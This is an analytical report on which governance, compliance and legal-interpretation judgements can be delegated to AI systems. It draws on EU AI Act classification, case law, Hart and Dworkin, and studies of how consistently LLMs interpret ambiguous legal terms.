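# Which governance and risk judgements can be delegated to AI systems, and which cannot

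## What it means to delegate a judgement to an AI system

Delegating a judgement to an AI system means letting the system's output settle a decision, without a person deciding the matter afresh. For example, a bank delegates the refusal of loans if it rejects every application below a certain computer-generated score. In decision support, the AI system's work informs a decision that a person then makes, as when a loan officer reads the score alongside the applicant's file and then makes up her own mind.

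Organisations have long used software in both ways, mostly for narrow tasks such as scoring and sorting. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text on request, have widened the range of tasks. An LLM can draft an interpretation of a regulation, a list of what might go wrong with a project, or an argument about whether a policy is fair. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that governance consists of research, analysis and writing of this kind, and suspects that nearly everyone who works on AI governance already uses chatbots for some of it.

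Many compliance and risk professionals say that people must decide what an unclear rule requires, how much risk is acceptable, and what is right, and that these judgements cannot be delegated to AI systems. Whether they are correct depends on what counts as delegating, which part of the judgement they are referring to, and what they mean by "cannot".

### Between advice and delegation

Most working arrangements fall between pure advice and full delegation. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank ranked these arrangements on a ten-level scale, which *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) reproduces. At the lowest level, a person considers the alternatives, chooses and acts. Further up, the computer offers a short list and suggests one option, but the person still decides. At level six, the computer decides, but a person can veto the decision before it takes effect.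 At level seven, the computer acts and must report afterwards, and at level eight it reports only if someone asks.

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a hospital model that classifies a patient as ineligible for emergency care. Under full automation, the classification bars the patient from care without human review. In a more cautious design, a nurse approves or overrides the classification before it takes effect.

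Offices often have an AI system draft a decision and a person sign it. Whether this is decision support or delegation depends on what the signer does. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation as adopting an AI recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than the matter would otherwise get. By that definition, the same official can use a system for support on a quiet day and delegate to it when ninety files are waiting. The definition is broad, since it also covers a signer who half-reads the draft and does decide something. But it rightly focuses on whether anyone worked through the matter, and a signature alone is poor evidence of that.

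The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute over credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court disagreed. A poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating the score already counts as the decision.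 The judges were worried that if the score were treated as mere preparation, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the automated decision from SCHUFA, which had officially decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one. The ruling interprets a single article of EU data protection law, but its test is useful well beyond credit because it gives more weight to how strongly the output influences the result than to who formally makes the decision.

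In another common arrangement, the AI system decides and a person hears appeals. This is still delegation, because a person makes a fresh decision only in the cases that are appealed, and the system's output is final for everyone else. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a public administration that uses an AI system to assign newly qualified teachers and doctors to posts. Candidates may appeal, but the system's allocation is decisive in practice because staff rely on it to finalise placements. Sometimes staff do not hear appeals at all. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes finance workers in an "arbiter" arrangement, where the system has authority over the decision and the workers explain it to the customer.

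*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) calls scales of automation contentious, partly because they leave out how people and machines work together. Another weakness for this report is that a single level describes the whole decision, although a system may do nearly all of one part and none of another.

### The four parts of a decision

Suppose a city must decide whether a café may put tables on the pavement. The decision has four parts:

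1. *Establishing the facts.* How wide is the pavement, and how many people use it at noon?
2. *Choosing the criterion.* How much clear space must remain, and whose needs set the figure?
3. *Applying the criterion to the case.* The rule requires two metres of clear space, and this pavement narrows to 1.9 metres beside one lamp post. Does it pass?
4. *Taking responsibility for the result.* Someone must give reasons to the café owner, or to the wheelchair user who complains, and must bear the consequences if the decision was a bad one. This is answerability.

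An AI system could measure the pavement from photographs, but that does not mean it should also choose the two-metre rule. Some parts of a task can be delegated when others cannot, and much of the dispute about AI judgement comes from treating the four parts as one.

The European Commission draws a similar distinction in its examples for the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which places heavier duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". In one example, a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits asks a chatbot for facts about an applicant, such as the applicant's age. The Commission would exempt that chatbot from the high-risk class as long as it only supplies existing information and the handler reviews it. If the chatbot instead helps apply the law to a particular case, by answering the handler's legal questions about a claim for care benefits,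 the Commission counts it as high-risk, even though the handler still makes the final decision and remains responsible for it.

In hiring, a system's risk classification depends on whether it chooses the criteria for the job. A system is exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already fixed, but high-risk if it generates the required qualifications itself from a rough description of the post.

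"High-risk" does not mean forbidden, so the contrast between these examples shows where the Commission thinks influence over people's lives is concentrated, but does not settle which judgements an organisation may delegate. The guidelines are also a non-binding draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, expects the final version by the end of 2026.

Even the choice of a criterion can be split between an AI system and a person. AI companies must set thresholds that trigger a full evaluation of a system's dangers. Caputo suggests that an AI system could do the research and propose the threshold, under clear guidance, while an accountable person accepts or rejects it. He draws on American administrative law, which lets Congress delegate rule-making to an expert agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. He calls the analysis preliminary, and the analogy leaves much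 open, including how clear the guidance must be before the system's proposal stops being a choice of values.

A person can remain responsible for a judgement even when an AI system does everything else involved in making it. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur. A lending model approves or declines applications, but regulators hold Diana responsible for its mistakes.

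The parts of a judgement overlap. Collecting facts requires some idea of which facts matter, and that idea comes from the criterion. A summary of a medical report that omits one line may decide the case before the handler opens the file. The Commission exempts summarising tools from the high-risk class only on the basis that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports themselves. An office that says it has delegated "only the facts" is therefore also claiming that someone on its staff would notice what was missing.

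### Four senses of "cannot"

"AI cannot make this judgement" can express four different claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The claim that a judgement cannot be delegated to an AI system may mean that the system does the task badly, or worse than the people who would otherwise do it. This can be tested. Holmes (2025), in *Where in the Loop?*, took the right approach by trying AI on 120 compliance tasks to find where people were most needed. A fair test compares the system with real people under the same conditions, since an ideal judge is not usually available. Partial evidence can mislead. The World Economic Forum cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. That is a strong reason not to let the tool make the final decision on those scans, but it is much weaker evidence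 about the other 98%, where doctor and tool may have made the same mistake. Findings about ability also go out of date quickly, because they describe particular systems at a particular date.

The claim that a judgement cannot be delegated to an AI system may mean that there is a *legal bar*. The evidence for such a bar is in statutes and court rulings, which can differ between countries. For instance, the CJEU interprets EU data protection law as prohibiting in principle, with exceptions, decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. A legislature can remove a legal bar, but until then it applies however good the model is.

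It may be a *moral or political objection*: delegation would be wrong even if the system performed well and the law allowed it. Caputo raises one when he warns that delegation may undermine the legitimacy of governance, and another when he suggests reserving critical risk thresholds for people, or for AI systems under close human direction, because of what those thresholds mean for human life. We assess such objections mainly by argument, for example by asking whether they would also condemn things we accept, such as leaving a decision to a committee of experts. Facts also matter, such as whether the people affected had any say. Some moral objections are really claims about ability. If the only thing wrong with letting a machine decide is that it makes biased errors, the objection no longer applies once those errors are eliminated.

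Saying that a judgement cannot be delegated to an AI system may also mean that delegation is *impossible in principle*, because the nature of the judgement rules out any system, however good. This differs from saying that systems cannot make the judgement yet. For example, perfectly predicting the vows a bride would make does not marry her. Someone might say the same of risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take on. If an organisation has to adopt its appetite, then even perfectly predicting the figure is not the same as adopting it. No test score can establish a claim of this kind. It depends on an analysis of the concept, and one genuine counterexample would refute it.

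Researchers also confuse lasting objections to delegating a judgement with temporary shortfalls in AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that people may never allow fully autonomous agents to make moral decisions, because contemporary agents severely lack the capacity for them. That lack of capacity is a temporary shortfall, so it doesn't support a lasting objection.

### What professionals mean when they say AI cannot judge

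Monye (2026), in *The Time to Set Rules Around AI Use Is Before — Not After*, gives the professional claim in full: algorithms "cannot weigh competing values, interpret ambiguous obligations" or exercise the discretion that regulated industries need, and they cannot determine whether an organisation's risk appetite has shifted. This sounds like a claim about ability, and the heading above it ("can & can't do (yet)") supports that reading. But earlier she rejects the idea that algorithms could manage an organisation "not because algorithms lack capability, but because capability is not the same as accountability", and then turns to the AI Act's legal requirements for human oversight. The article leaves unclear whether a better system would change her mind.

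The same mixture runs through the trade literature, much of it from firms that sell compliance software and services:

- Wolters Kluwer (2026) declares that regulatory interpretation "cannot be delegated to algorithms". It says that accuracy is not the issue and that banks must be able to defend their decisions, then argues from how complicated the rules are, which is a point about difficulty.
- ViClarity's *Don’t Hand These Compliance Tasks Over to AI (Yet)* holds that vague rules need more than pattern recognition. RegTech Analyst's *Why GRC still needs humans in the age of AI* (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance) follows it so closely that the two hardly count as independent support.
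- Hyperproof's *Where Humans Must Remain in the Loop of AI Automation (For Now)* asserts that algorithms "cannot calculate" an organisation's qualitative risk appetite. The sentence reads as an impossibility and the title as a postponement.
- Onspring reasons that setting risk tolerance is "value-based", and so not well suited to AI. That a choice depends on values may be a reason to care who makes it. It does not show that a machine would make it badly.

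The argument is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the claim. Someone must answer for the decision, which is a reason to keep the fourth part with a person. It does not follow that an AI system misreads ambiguous rules, or that a person must do the reading. That would require the further premise that nobody can answer for a reading they did not work out themselves, yet ministers do so every day when they act on their lawyers' advice. The premise still has some force, because a minister can question the lawyers and get a second opinion, whereas an official who cannot tell a good reading from a bad one answers for it only in the sense of taking the blame.

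### An invented example: the benefits office

A public benefits office in an EU country receives 10,000 claims for housing support each month, of which about 200 are fraudulent. Caseworkers currently choose which claims to check, partly by hunch. A supplier offers the office an AI tool that scores every claim, using the application form and past payment records. A caseworker would investigate claims that score above a cut-off before the office pays them. Each investigation takes three weeks on average. The office would pay the rest without a fraud check.

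The supplier ran the tool on old claims. With a high cut-off, it flagged 500 claims a month, of which 100 were fraudulent and 400 honest. With a lower cut-off, it flagged 1,000, of which 140 were fraudulent and 860 honest. At both settings, it flagged people who had irregular earnings or had recently moved more often than others. The office does not know whether these groups commit more fraud or whether earlier caseworkers checked them more.

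A caseworker decides whether each flagged claim is fraudulent, but the tool's output alone determines who has to wait three weeks and which claims go unchecked.

Before it buys the tool, the office must settle three questions, one of which is whether the tool is "high-risk" under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it is unlikely to do serious harm, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The supplier says its tool only sorts. The duties for systems on the list apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

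The office must also decide how many honest claimants it may delay to catch a given amount of fraud, when some of them will be late with the rent as a result. And it must decide whether it is fair to sort people this way at all, since those who wait longest may be those whose earnings and addresses change most often.

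## How unclear regulations get settled

A regulation is ambiguous when competent readers can reasonably apply it to the same facts in different ways. For example, the AI Act exempts some systems that perform a "preparatory task". The supplier of the benefits office's scoring tool and a sceptical lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether scoring claims is preparatory.

A careful reader can work out what some unclear rules mean, but others leave a decision for someone to make. How far an AI system could settle an unclear rule depends partly on which kind it is, and therefore on how the ambiguity arose.

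### Where ambiguity comes from

A word can be unclear because it has several distinct meanings or because its one meaning has no exact boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates the first with "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and the second with "tall", which has no exact height at which it starts to apply. Many legal terms are unclear in both ways. A regulator who specifies that "harmful" means emotionally harmful must still decide how much distress is enough.

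The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every general rule leaves some cases unclear. In his best-known example, a rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this *open texture*, and he thought that better drafting could reduce it but never remove it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his two reasons, our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". Legislators do not know which situations will arise, and they have not decided what they want to happen in situations they have not foreseen. New technology often exposes both problems. Councillors who banned vehicles from a park in 1960 would not have foreseen delivery robots, and would have had no view on whether a quiet robot that blocks the path is the kind of nuisance they were trying to prevent.

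Legislators can also choose how much to settle in advance. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, specifies beforehand what drivers must do, while a *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves much of that to whoever judges the driver afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. "Appropriate" is a standard, and so is "acceptable" in the AI Act's clause on the risk left after safeguards.

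The uncertainty that standards leave can also be an advantage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that some uncertainty keeps people alert to their surroundings. She points to evidence that removing signs and markings from some streets can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers have to watch the people around them.

Two provisions can each be clear and still conflict. A safety regulation might require a firm to keep staff records for ten years, while a privacy regulation requires it to delete them after five. Lawyers have conventions for resolving these conflicts, such as preferring the later law to the earlier one and the specific law to the general one. These two conventions give opposite answers when the earlier law is more specific.

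Diplomats sometimes leave treaty clauses deliberately vague so that states with different interests can sign, and legislators do much the same when they cannot agree. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a "stationary source" of air pollution meant a whole factory or each piece of equipment inside it. The Court suggested that neither answer might have had enough support in Congress, and that both sides might have accepted the risk of leaving the choice to the environmental agency. An interpreter cannot settle the meaning of such a clause by looking for what its drafters agreed on, because they never agreed.

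### From rival readings to a ruling

Suppose an ambulance driver appeals against a fine for entering Hart's park to reach a man who had collapsed. The judge first sets out the possible readings of "vehicle", which might mean anything with wheels and an engine, or only ordinary traffic.

She then tests each reading. The text supports the fine, since an ambulance is a vehicle by the dictionary definition and the rule lists no exceptions. The rule's purpose probably supports the driver if the council wanted to keep visitors safe, but may support the fine if it wanted to protect the grass. Precedent may help too. If an earlier judge let a park-keeper's lorry in, this might show that the ban exempts vehicles that serve visitors, or only that it exempts the council's own staff.

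When more than one reading passes these tests, the judge has to choose. In Caputo's simplified account of adjudication, the judge chooses by considering justice, policy or principle, and then gives reasons that later judges can use when they treat the case as a precedent. The losing side can appeal, and a higher court can replace the judge's reading with its own.

An AI system could list the possible readings of the park rule and find the lorry case, and the judge could check its work before relying on it. Choosing between the remaining readings is harder to check, because the usual tests have already failed to decide between them. The losing side also has a right to appeal against whoever made the decision, and no amount of skill in reading the rule creates that right.

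### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Hart thought that judges find and apply existing law in the settled core of a rule, but must make a little new law at its edges, where existing law does not determine an answer. There, a judge must balance the competing interests responsibly and give reasons for her decision, but she cannot truthfully claim that the law already contained her answer.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He argued that law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles still guide a judge when the rules don't settle a case. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889 in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin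 thought this principle was already part of the law when the judges applied it.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin described a judge who looks for the interpretation that best fits past legal decisions and shows them in their best moral light. He held that there is nearly always a right answer, even when capable lawyers disagree and none of them can prove the others wrong. Hart replied, in a postscript published after his death, that principles also conflict and sometimes fail to give an answer, so judges must use their own judgement in some cases.

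This disagreement affects what it would mean for an AI system to be good at interpretation. If Dworkin is right, a system could be correct or mistaken about a hard case, and an accurate one would be valuable. But finding the right answer would still require moral judgement, and nobody has a list of correct answers to test the system against. If Hart is right, accuracy matters less in hard cases because the law does not yet contain an answer. A system could still be consistent, well-informed or fair, but we would first have to ask who should make the choice.

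The dispute matters less if hard cases are rare, but nobody knows how common they are. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges tend to describe only a small minority of their cases as hard. Economic models predict the opposite, because people should settle easy cases before they reach a judge.

### The benefits office and Article 6(3)

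The benefits office can take the same steps to find out whether its scoring tool is high-risk under the AI Act.

The analysis would start with point 5(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers evaluating eligibility for essential benefits, and the supplier could argue that looking for fraud is different. But point 5(b), on credit scoring, expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the lack of a similar exclusion in point 5(a) suggests that the legislators did not intend one.

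The European Commission reaches the same conclusion in its draft guidelines, which count housing benefits as essential. In an example very close to this case, a system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud and a case handler investigates them. The Commission treats the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

The supplier would next rely on Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions. Two cover systems that improve work a person has already completed or check completed decisions for unusual patterns. The office's tool does neither, because it scores claims before a caseworker has assessed them. The other two cover a "narrow procedural task" and a "preparatory task".

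The office's tool probably doesn't qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because it scores claims, and the Commission says that a system which scores or ranks its inputs will usually fall outside the exemption. The supplier could point to Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a procedural task. The Commission accepts that sorting school applications by the year group applied for is procedural, but it excludes tasks that involve value judgements.

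The supplier's better argument is that the score is a preparatory task, because it comes before the caseworker's investigation. But Recital 53 also requires a preparatory task to have very little effect on the assessment that follows. On the Commission's reading, the output must be general information, such as references to the relevant legal provisions, and not an evaluation of the particular case. The office's plan weakens the argument further. At the high cut-off, the office would pay 9,500 of its 10,000 monthly claims without a fraud check, so the score cannot be preparation for a later fraud assessment of those claims.

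The profiling clause in Article 6(3) overrides the exemptions, so a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is procedural or preparatory. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements. It would be hard for the supplier to argue that its tool evaluates only claims and not the people making them, because the tool uses people's payment records to predict fraud and flags those with irregular earnings or recent moves more often than others. The Commission accepts a similar argument for customs systems, but those assess the risk posed by goods.

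The tool is therefore very likely to be high-risk, even with a caseworker involved. The Commission says explicitly that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human to the process.

The profiling point is close to what Hart would call the core of the rule. The meaning of "preparatory" is less settled. Article 6(3) does not say that preparatory output must be general information, so Hart might say the Commission is proposing a little new law. Dworkin might say the Commission has worked out what the exemption's purpose already implied.

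Only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question. The Commission published them in draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines and that they will not be binding even when final. Secure Privacy still expects regulators to start from the Commission's reading, so an organisation that rejects it will need to document sound reasons for doing so.

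The supplier classifies the tool first. If it claims an exemption, it must document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database, where the office can check the entry. A regulator can overrule the supplier, and can fine it for misclassifying the tool to avoid the rules.

The 2026 amendments postponed the start of the duties for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. Under the Commission's draft, if a system was already on the market before 2 August 2026, suppliers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly in the meantime. The draft dates from May, so the office should check that cut-off against the amended Act before relying on it.

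### Ambiguity collapse

An official might skip this analysis and ask an LLM whether a tool that sorts benefit claims is exempt. The LLM might say yes, because sorting is a preparatory task. The official would then not learn that the Commission reads "preparatory" differently, or that the profiling clause makes the question irrelevant.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when an LLM is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. They describe nine harms this can cause. Some affect how people reason, some distort the answer they receive, and others build up across society as many people rely on the same systems.

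| Harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | People stop thinking through the alternatives | A museum chatbot explains what a painting means, so visitors do not work it out |
| Pedagogical erosion | People lose or never develop the skill of interpretation | A tutoring chatbot gives the green light in *The Great Gatsby* one settled meaning |
| Displacement of interpretive authority | Power over meaning moves from accountable people to those who build and deploy AI | Judges ask an LLM for the "ordinary meaning" of a legal term |
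| Epistemic narrowing | Alternative readings and borderline cases disappear from view | An Iowa school district uses ChatGPT to find library books containing "sex acts", and a borderline book such as the Bible gets a yes or a no |
| Normative smuggling | The system's values replace the user's but look neutral | A manager asks for the "most qualified" candidate, and the LLM chooses what "qualified" means |
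| Interpretive lock-in | An early reading becomes the default | An LLM labels posts as "toxic", and later researchers treat its labels as fact |
| Monoculture | Different systems settle a term in the same way | LLMs asked for "prominent figures" name the same few people across languages |
| Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses, or lose a vague term that let them cooperate | LLMs give different users different meanings of "equality", and the users talk past each other |
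| Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to live with open questions | Regular users of AI assistants grow uncomfortable with problems that have no clear answer |

The evidence for these harms is uneven. The Iowa district did use ChatGPT to screen its catalogue, but the "equality" example is hypothetical and the evidence for the last harm comes from popular articles. The paper classifies the harms and leaves other researchers to measure how often they occur.

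People also routinely settle ambiguous terms, and a judge has to pick one reading to decide a case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that an LLM must often choose an interpretation to be useful. They argue that its choices deserve particular attention because a single system answers so many people, because users tend to treat its confident prose as final, and because it usually lacks the procedures people have for challenging a court. I find the last reason the most persuasive in law. A judge also rules out other readings, but she must normally explain why, and the losing side can use her explanation to appeal.

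Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), in which an American appeal court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked LLMs about the word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this assumes there is one correct answer, when "landscaping" could refer to improving a garden's appearance or to altering land for practical use. The objection is fair, but Newsom used the LLMs as decision support, and the court decided the case on another ground. He also partly reduced the danger by describing the exercise in a separate opinion, where other lawyers could criticise it. An applicant has much less to challenge when an official pastes an LLM's answer into a refusal letter.

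AI systems can also help reveal ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process in which a model judges the same post under several paraphrases of a policy. If its verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who wrote the policy. The researchers would not treat agreement as proof that a term is clear, because several systems may share a hidden assumption. Experiments are needed to show how well LLMs detect and explain rival readings, but a system that did both reliably would avoid much of the harm in the table.

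### Authority as well as skill

An AI system might interpret rules brilliantly and still lack the authority to settle what they mean. Hart used the example of an official scorer in a game. Spectators can also count the points, and may count better, but only the scorer's ruling fixes the result. The scorer can still be wrong, because the scoring rule doesn't depend on what he says. An AI system's reading of a regulation is like a spectator's count unless someone with authority adopts it or authorizes the system to make rulings itself.

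In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must use independent judgement when they interpret unclear federal statutes. Fishing companies had challenged an agency rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute did not clearly say whether the agency could do this. The decision overruled *Chevron*, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still give weight to an agency's interpretation, but they may not defer to it merely because the statute is ambiguous.

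Chief Justice Roberts based this on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which reviewing courts decide questions of law. He also wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", a view closer to Dworkin's than to Hart's. Justice Kagan, dissenting, argued that filling gaps in statutes often requires policy choices or scientific knowledge, for example to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. She thought that Congress would usually want an expert agency to answer such questions, and that agencies are more accountable to voters than judges are.

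The ruling supports the argument that interpretation requires authority, since courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading because of its expertise. But it does not fully separate authority from skill, because Roberts also claimed that courts are better than agencies at resolving statutory ambiguity, which Kagan's dissent disputes. Most clearly, the case bars American judges from deferring to a federal agency simply because a statute is unclear. It would be surprising if they could defer to an AI system for the same reason.

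A legislature can also move this authority. Roberts accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by using the words "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts then check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion and reasons properly. Whether an official who receives such discretion may pass it on to a machine is a separate legal question. *Loper Bright* does not suggest that interpretive authority must by its nature belong to a person.

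The authority argument still allows an AI system to find and compare the readings, much as lawyers do for a minister, provided someone entitled to decide adopts one. The argument is strongest where legislators deliberately left a choice open. On Hart's view, whoever fills such a gap makes law, and the people who must obey that law have good reason to want a lawmaker they can question or remove.

### Whether a prediction could serve instead

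Some supporters of AI interpretation think a good prediction would serve as well as a judge's own reading and cost much less. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the argument, an LLM trained on a vast amount of ordinary writing may be a better guide to how most people use a word than a judge with a dictionary. It could also be more consistent, and would make it harder for judges to pick whichever dictionary suits them.

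This is a reasonable way to research ordinary usage, but the majority reading is not always what the law requires. If 55 out of 100 people think an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" in Hart's park, the system could correctly report the majority view without showing that people are almost evenly divided. For technical phrases such as "preparatory task", most people have no view. And if legislators left "reasonable" for an agency to define, the agency would still have to make that policy choice, whatever a survey of usage found.

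Other supporters want to predict what courts will decide. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as such predictions. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, describes a modern version of this idea from Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Aidid and Alarie imagine a legal system in which computers can answer practically any legal question immediately and fairly. They argue that uncertainty benefits powerful people and makes legal advice too expensive for others. They report more than 90% accuracy in predicting rulings on one American tax doctrine.

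Predictions for ordinary lawsuits are much less accurate. Lera and colleagues trained a model on the court records of American civil cases and tested it on more than 20,000 later ones to forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was correct 61% of the time. When it gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was correct 95–97% of the time. Extra information about the facts, judge and lawyers improved forecasts in predictable cases but helped little in unpredictable ones. The study measured uncertainty about outcomes, which can come from disputed facts or bargaining as well as from unclear law. Even so, the results suggest that prediction works less well on the hard questions people most need help with.

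Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even perfect accuracy would not solve the problem. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every word of a judge's decision from patterns in earlier texts. If it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, the real explanation for the order is that certain words tend to follow others. Tom wants to know why he *ought* to pay, and a correlation is no answer to that question, not even a bad one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that any AI built on correlations has this defect.

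His argument works against the monster because he stipulates that it can only predict text. It is more doubtful that every future AI system must be like the monster. We could also describe a judge's brain as a physical process, but that would not show that she lacks reasons. The argument also does not rule out using AI for decision support. A judge who reads an AI system's proposed reasons, tests them and agrees with them can give them to Tom as her own.

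Markou objects that prediction would hide human discretion. People would still choose the data, set the thresholds and decide how to handle exceptions, but they would do so while building the system, and Tom could not easily challenge their choices. Markou also cites the researcher Reuben Binns, who points out that one new precedent can overturn old ones, whereas one new data point may barely change a model's predictions. Markou concludes that the resulting system would no longer be law. That seems too strong for a tool that forecasts routine cases and leaves people free to go to court, but it is a serious worry about a tool that replaces the court.

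Prediction is therefore more useful to people who must follow the law than to those who must rule on it. The benefits office's interpretation of Article 6(3) binds no one, so the office wants to know how a regulator or the CJEU would probably read it. A lawyer's advice is also a forecast of that. Because the duties are not yet in force, both a lawyer and an AI system would have to rely on the text, the draft guidelines and analogies with other laws. But if the CJEU tried to settle the meaning of "preparatory task" by predicting its own ruling, it would still have to decide what that ruling should be.

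## How AI systems perform when legal texts are unclear

In two 2024 cases, including the *Snell* trampoline case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the *ordinary meaning* of a legal phrase, the sense that everyday English speakers would give it. American judges usually look for this in a dictionary, but the dictionaries did not help in *Snell*. Scher (2025) explains in *Beyond Words* that one dictionary limited "landscaping" to natural features, which would exclude garden lights, while another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. Newsom thought both jobs were landscaping. "As a lark", he asked ChatGPT, which defined the word as altering land for aesthetic or practical purposes, in line with his intuition.

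In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, and federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant. Their replies varied slightly but consistently defined it as requiring bodily contact or a physical device. The court held that the gun was enough because it left the cashier no choice but to stay where he was. Newsom agreed with that ruling in full, so the chatbots' definition conflicted with the result he voted for.

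Newsom argued that LLMs are a good guide to ordinary usage because of the text they are trained on. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes his description of that text, which ranges from Hemingway and doctoral dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads". Later, in *Deleon*, he claimed less, suggesting that LLMs might play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries.

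This argument assumes that a model will give the same answer however a judge phrases the question, and that its answer will match what ordinary readers think. Newsom's thirty queries could not establish either assumption. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi has pointed out that much of the variation between repeated replies comes from "temperature", a setting that controls how often the system picks a less probable word. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its top-ranked answer, even if another answer came a close second. A researcher therefore has to reword the question to test whether the answer is stable.

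### One question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short scenarios about insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car's accessories, and a minor accident breaks the GPS unit inside the car. The question is whether ordinary speakers of English would call the GPS unit an "accessory".

The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. The plainest asked whether the insurance covered Steve, "yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", added the word "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about the cover, or offered two lettered options in either order. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so the conclusion should have too.

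Across 15 models and 138 scenarios, a model reached the same conclusion under every wording in only nine of 2,070 combinations.

Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when the question was worded most plainly, and Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. A model that favours "yes" will contradict itself when the question is negated, because "yes" to "Is Steve covered?" means the opposite of "yes" to "Is Steve not covered?" The results for these models therefore reveal little about how they interpret "accessory".

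The figure of nine in 2,070 also scores the others severely, because one inconsistent answer across nine wordings counts as failure. One wording asks whether the model *disagrees* that the insurance does *not* cover Steve, which the researchers accept is hard for people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only five of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125. In the other 13 scenarios, almost a tenth, three or four of the wordings would have given a judge the opposite answer from the rest.

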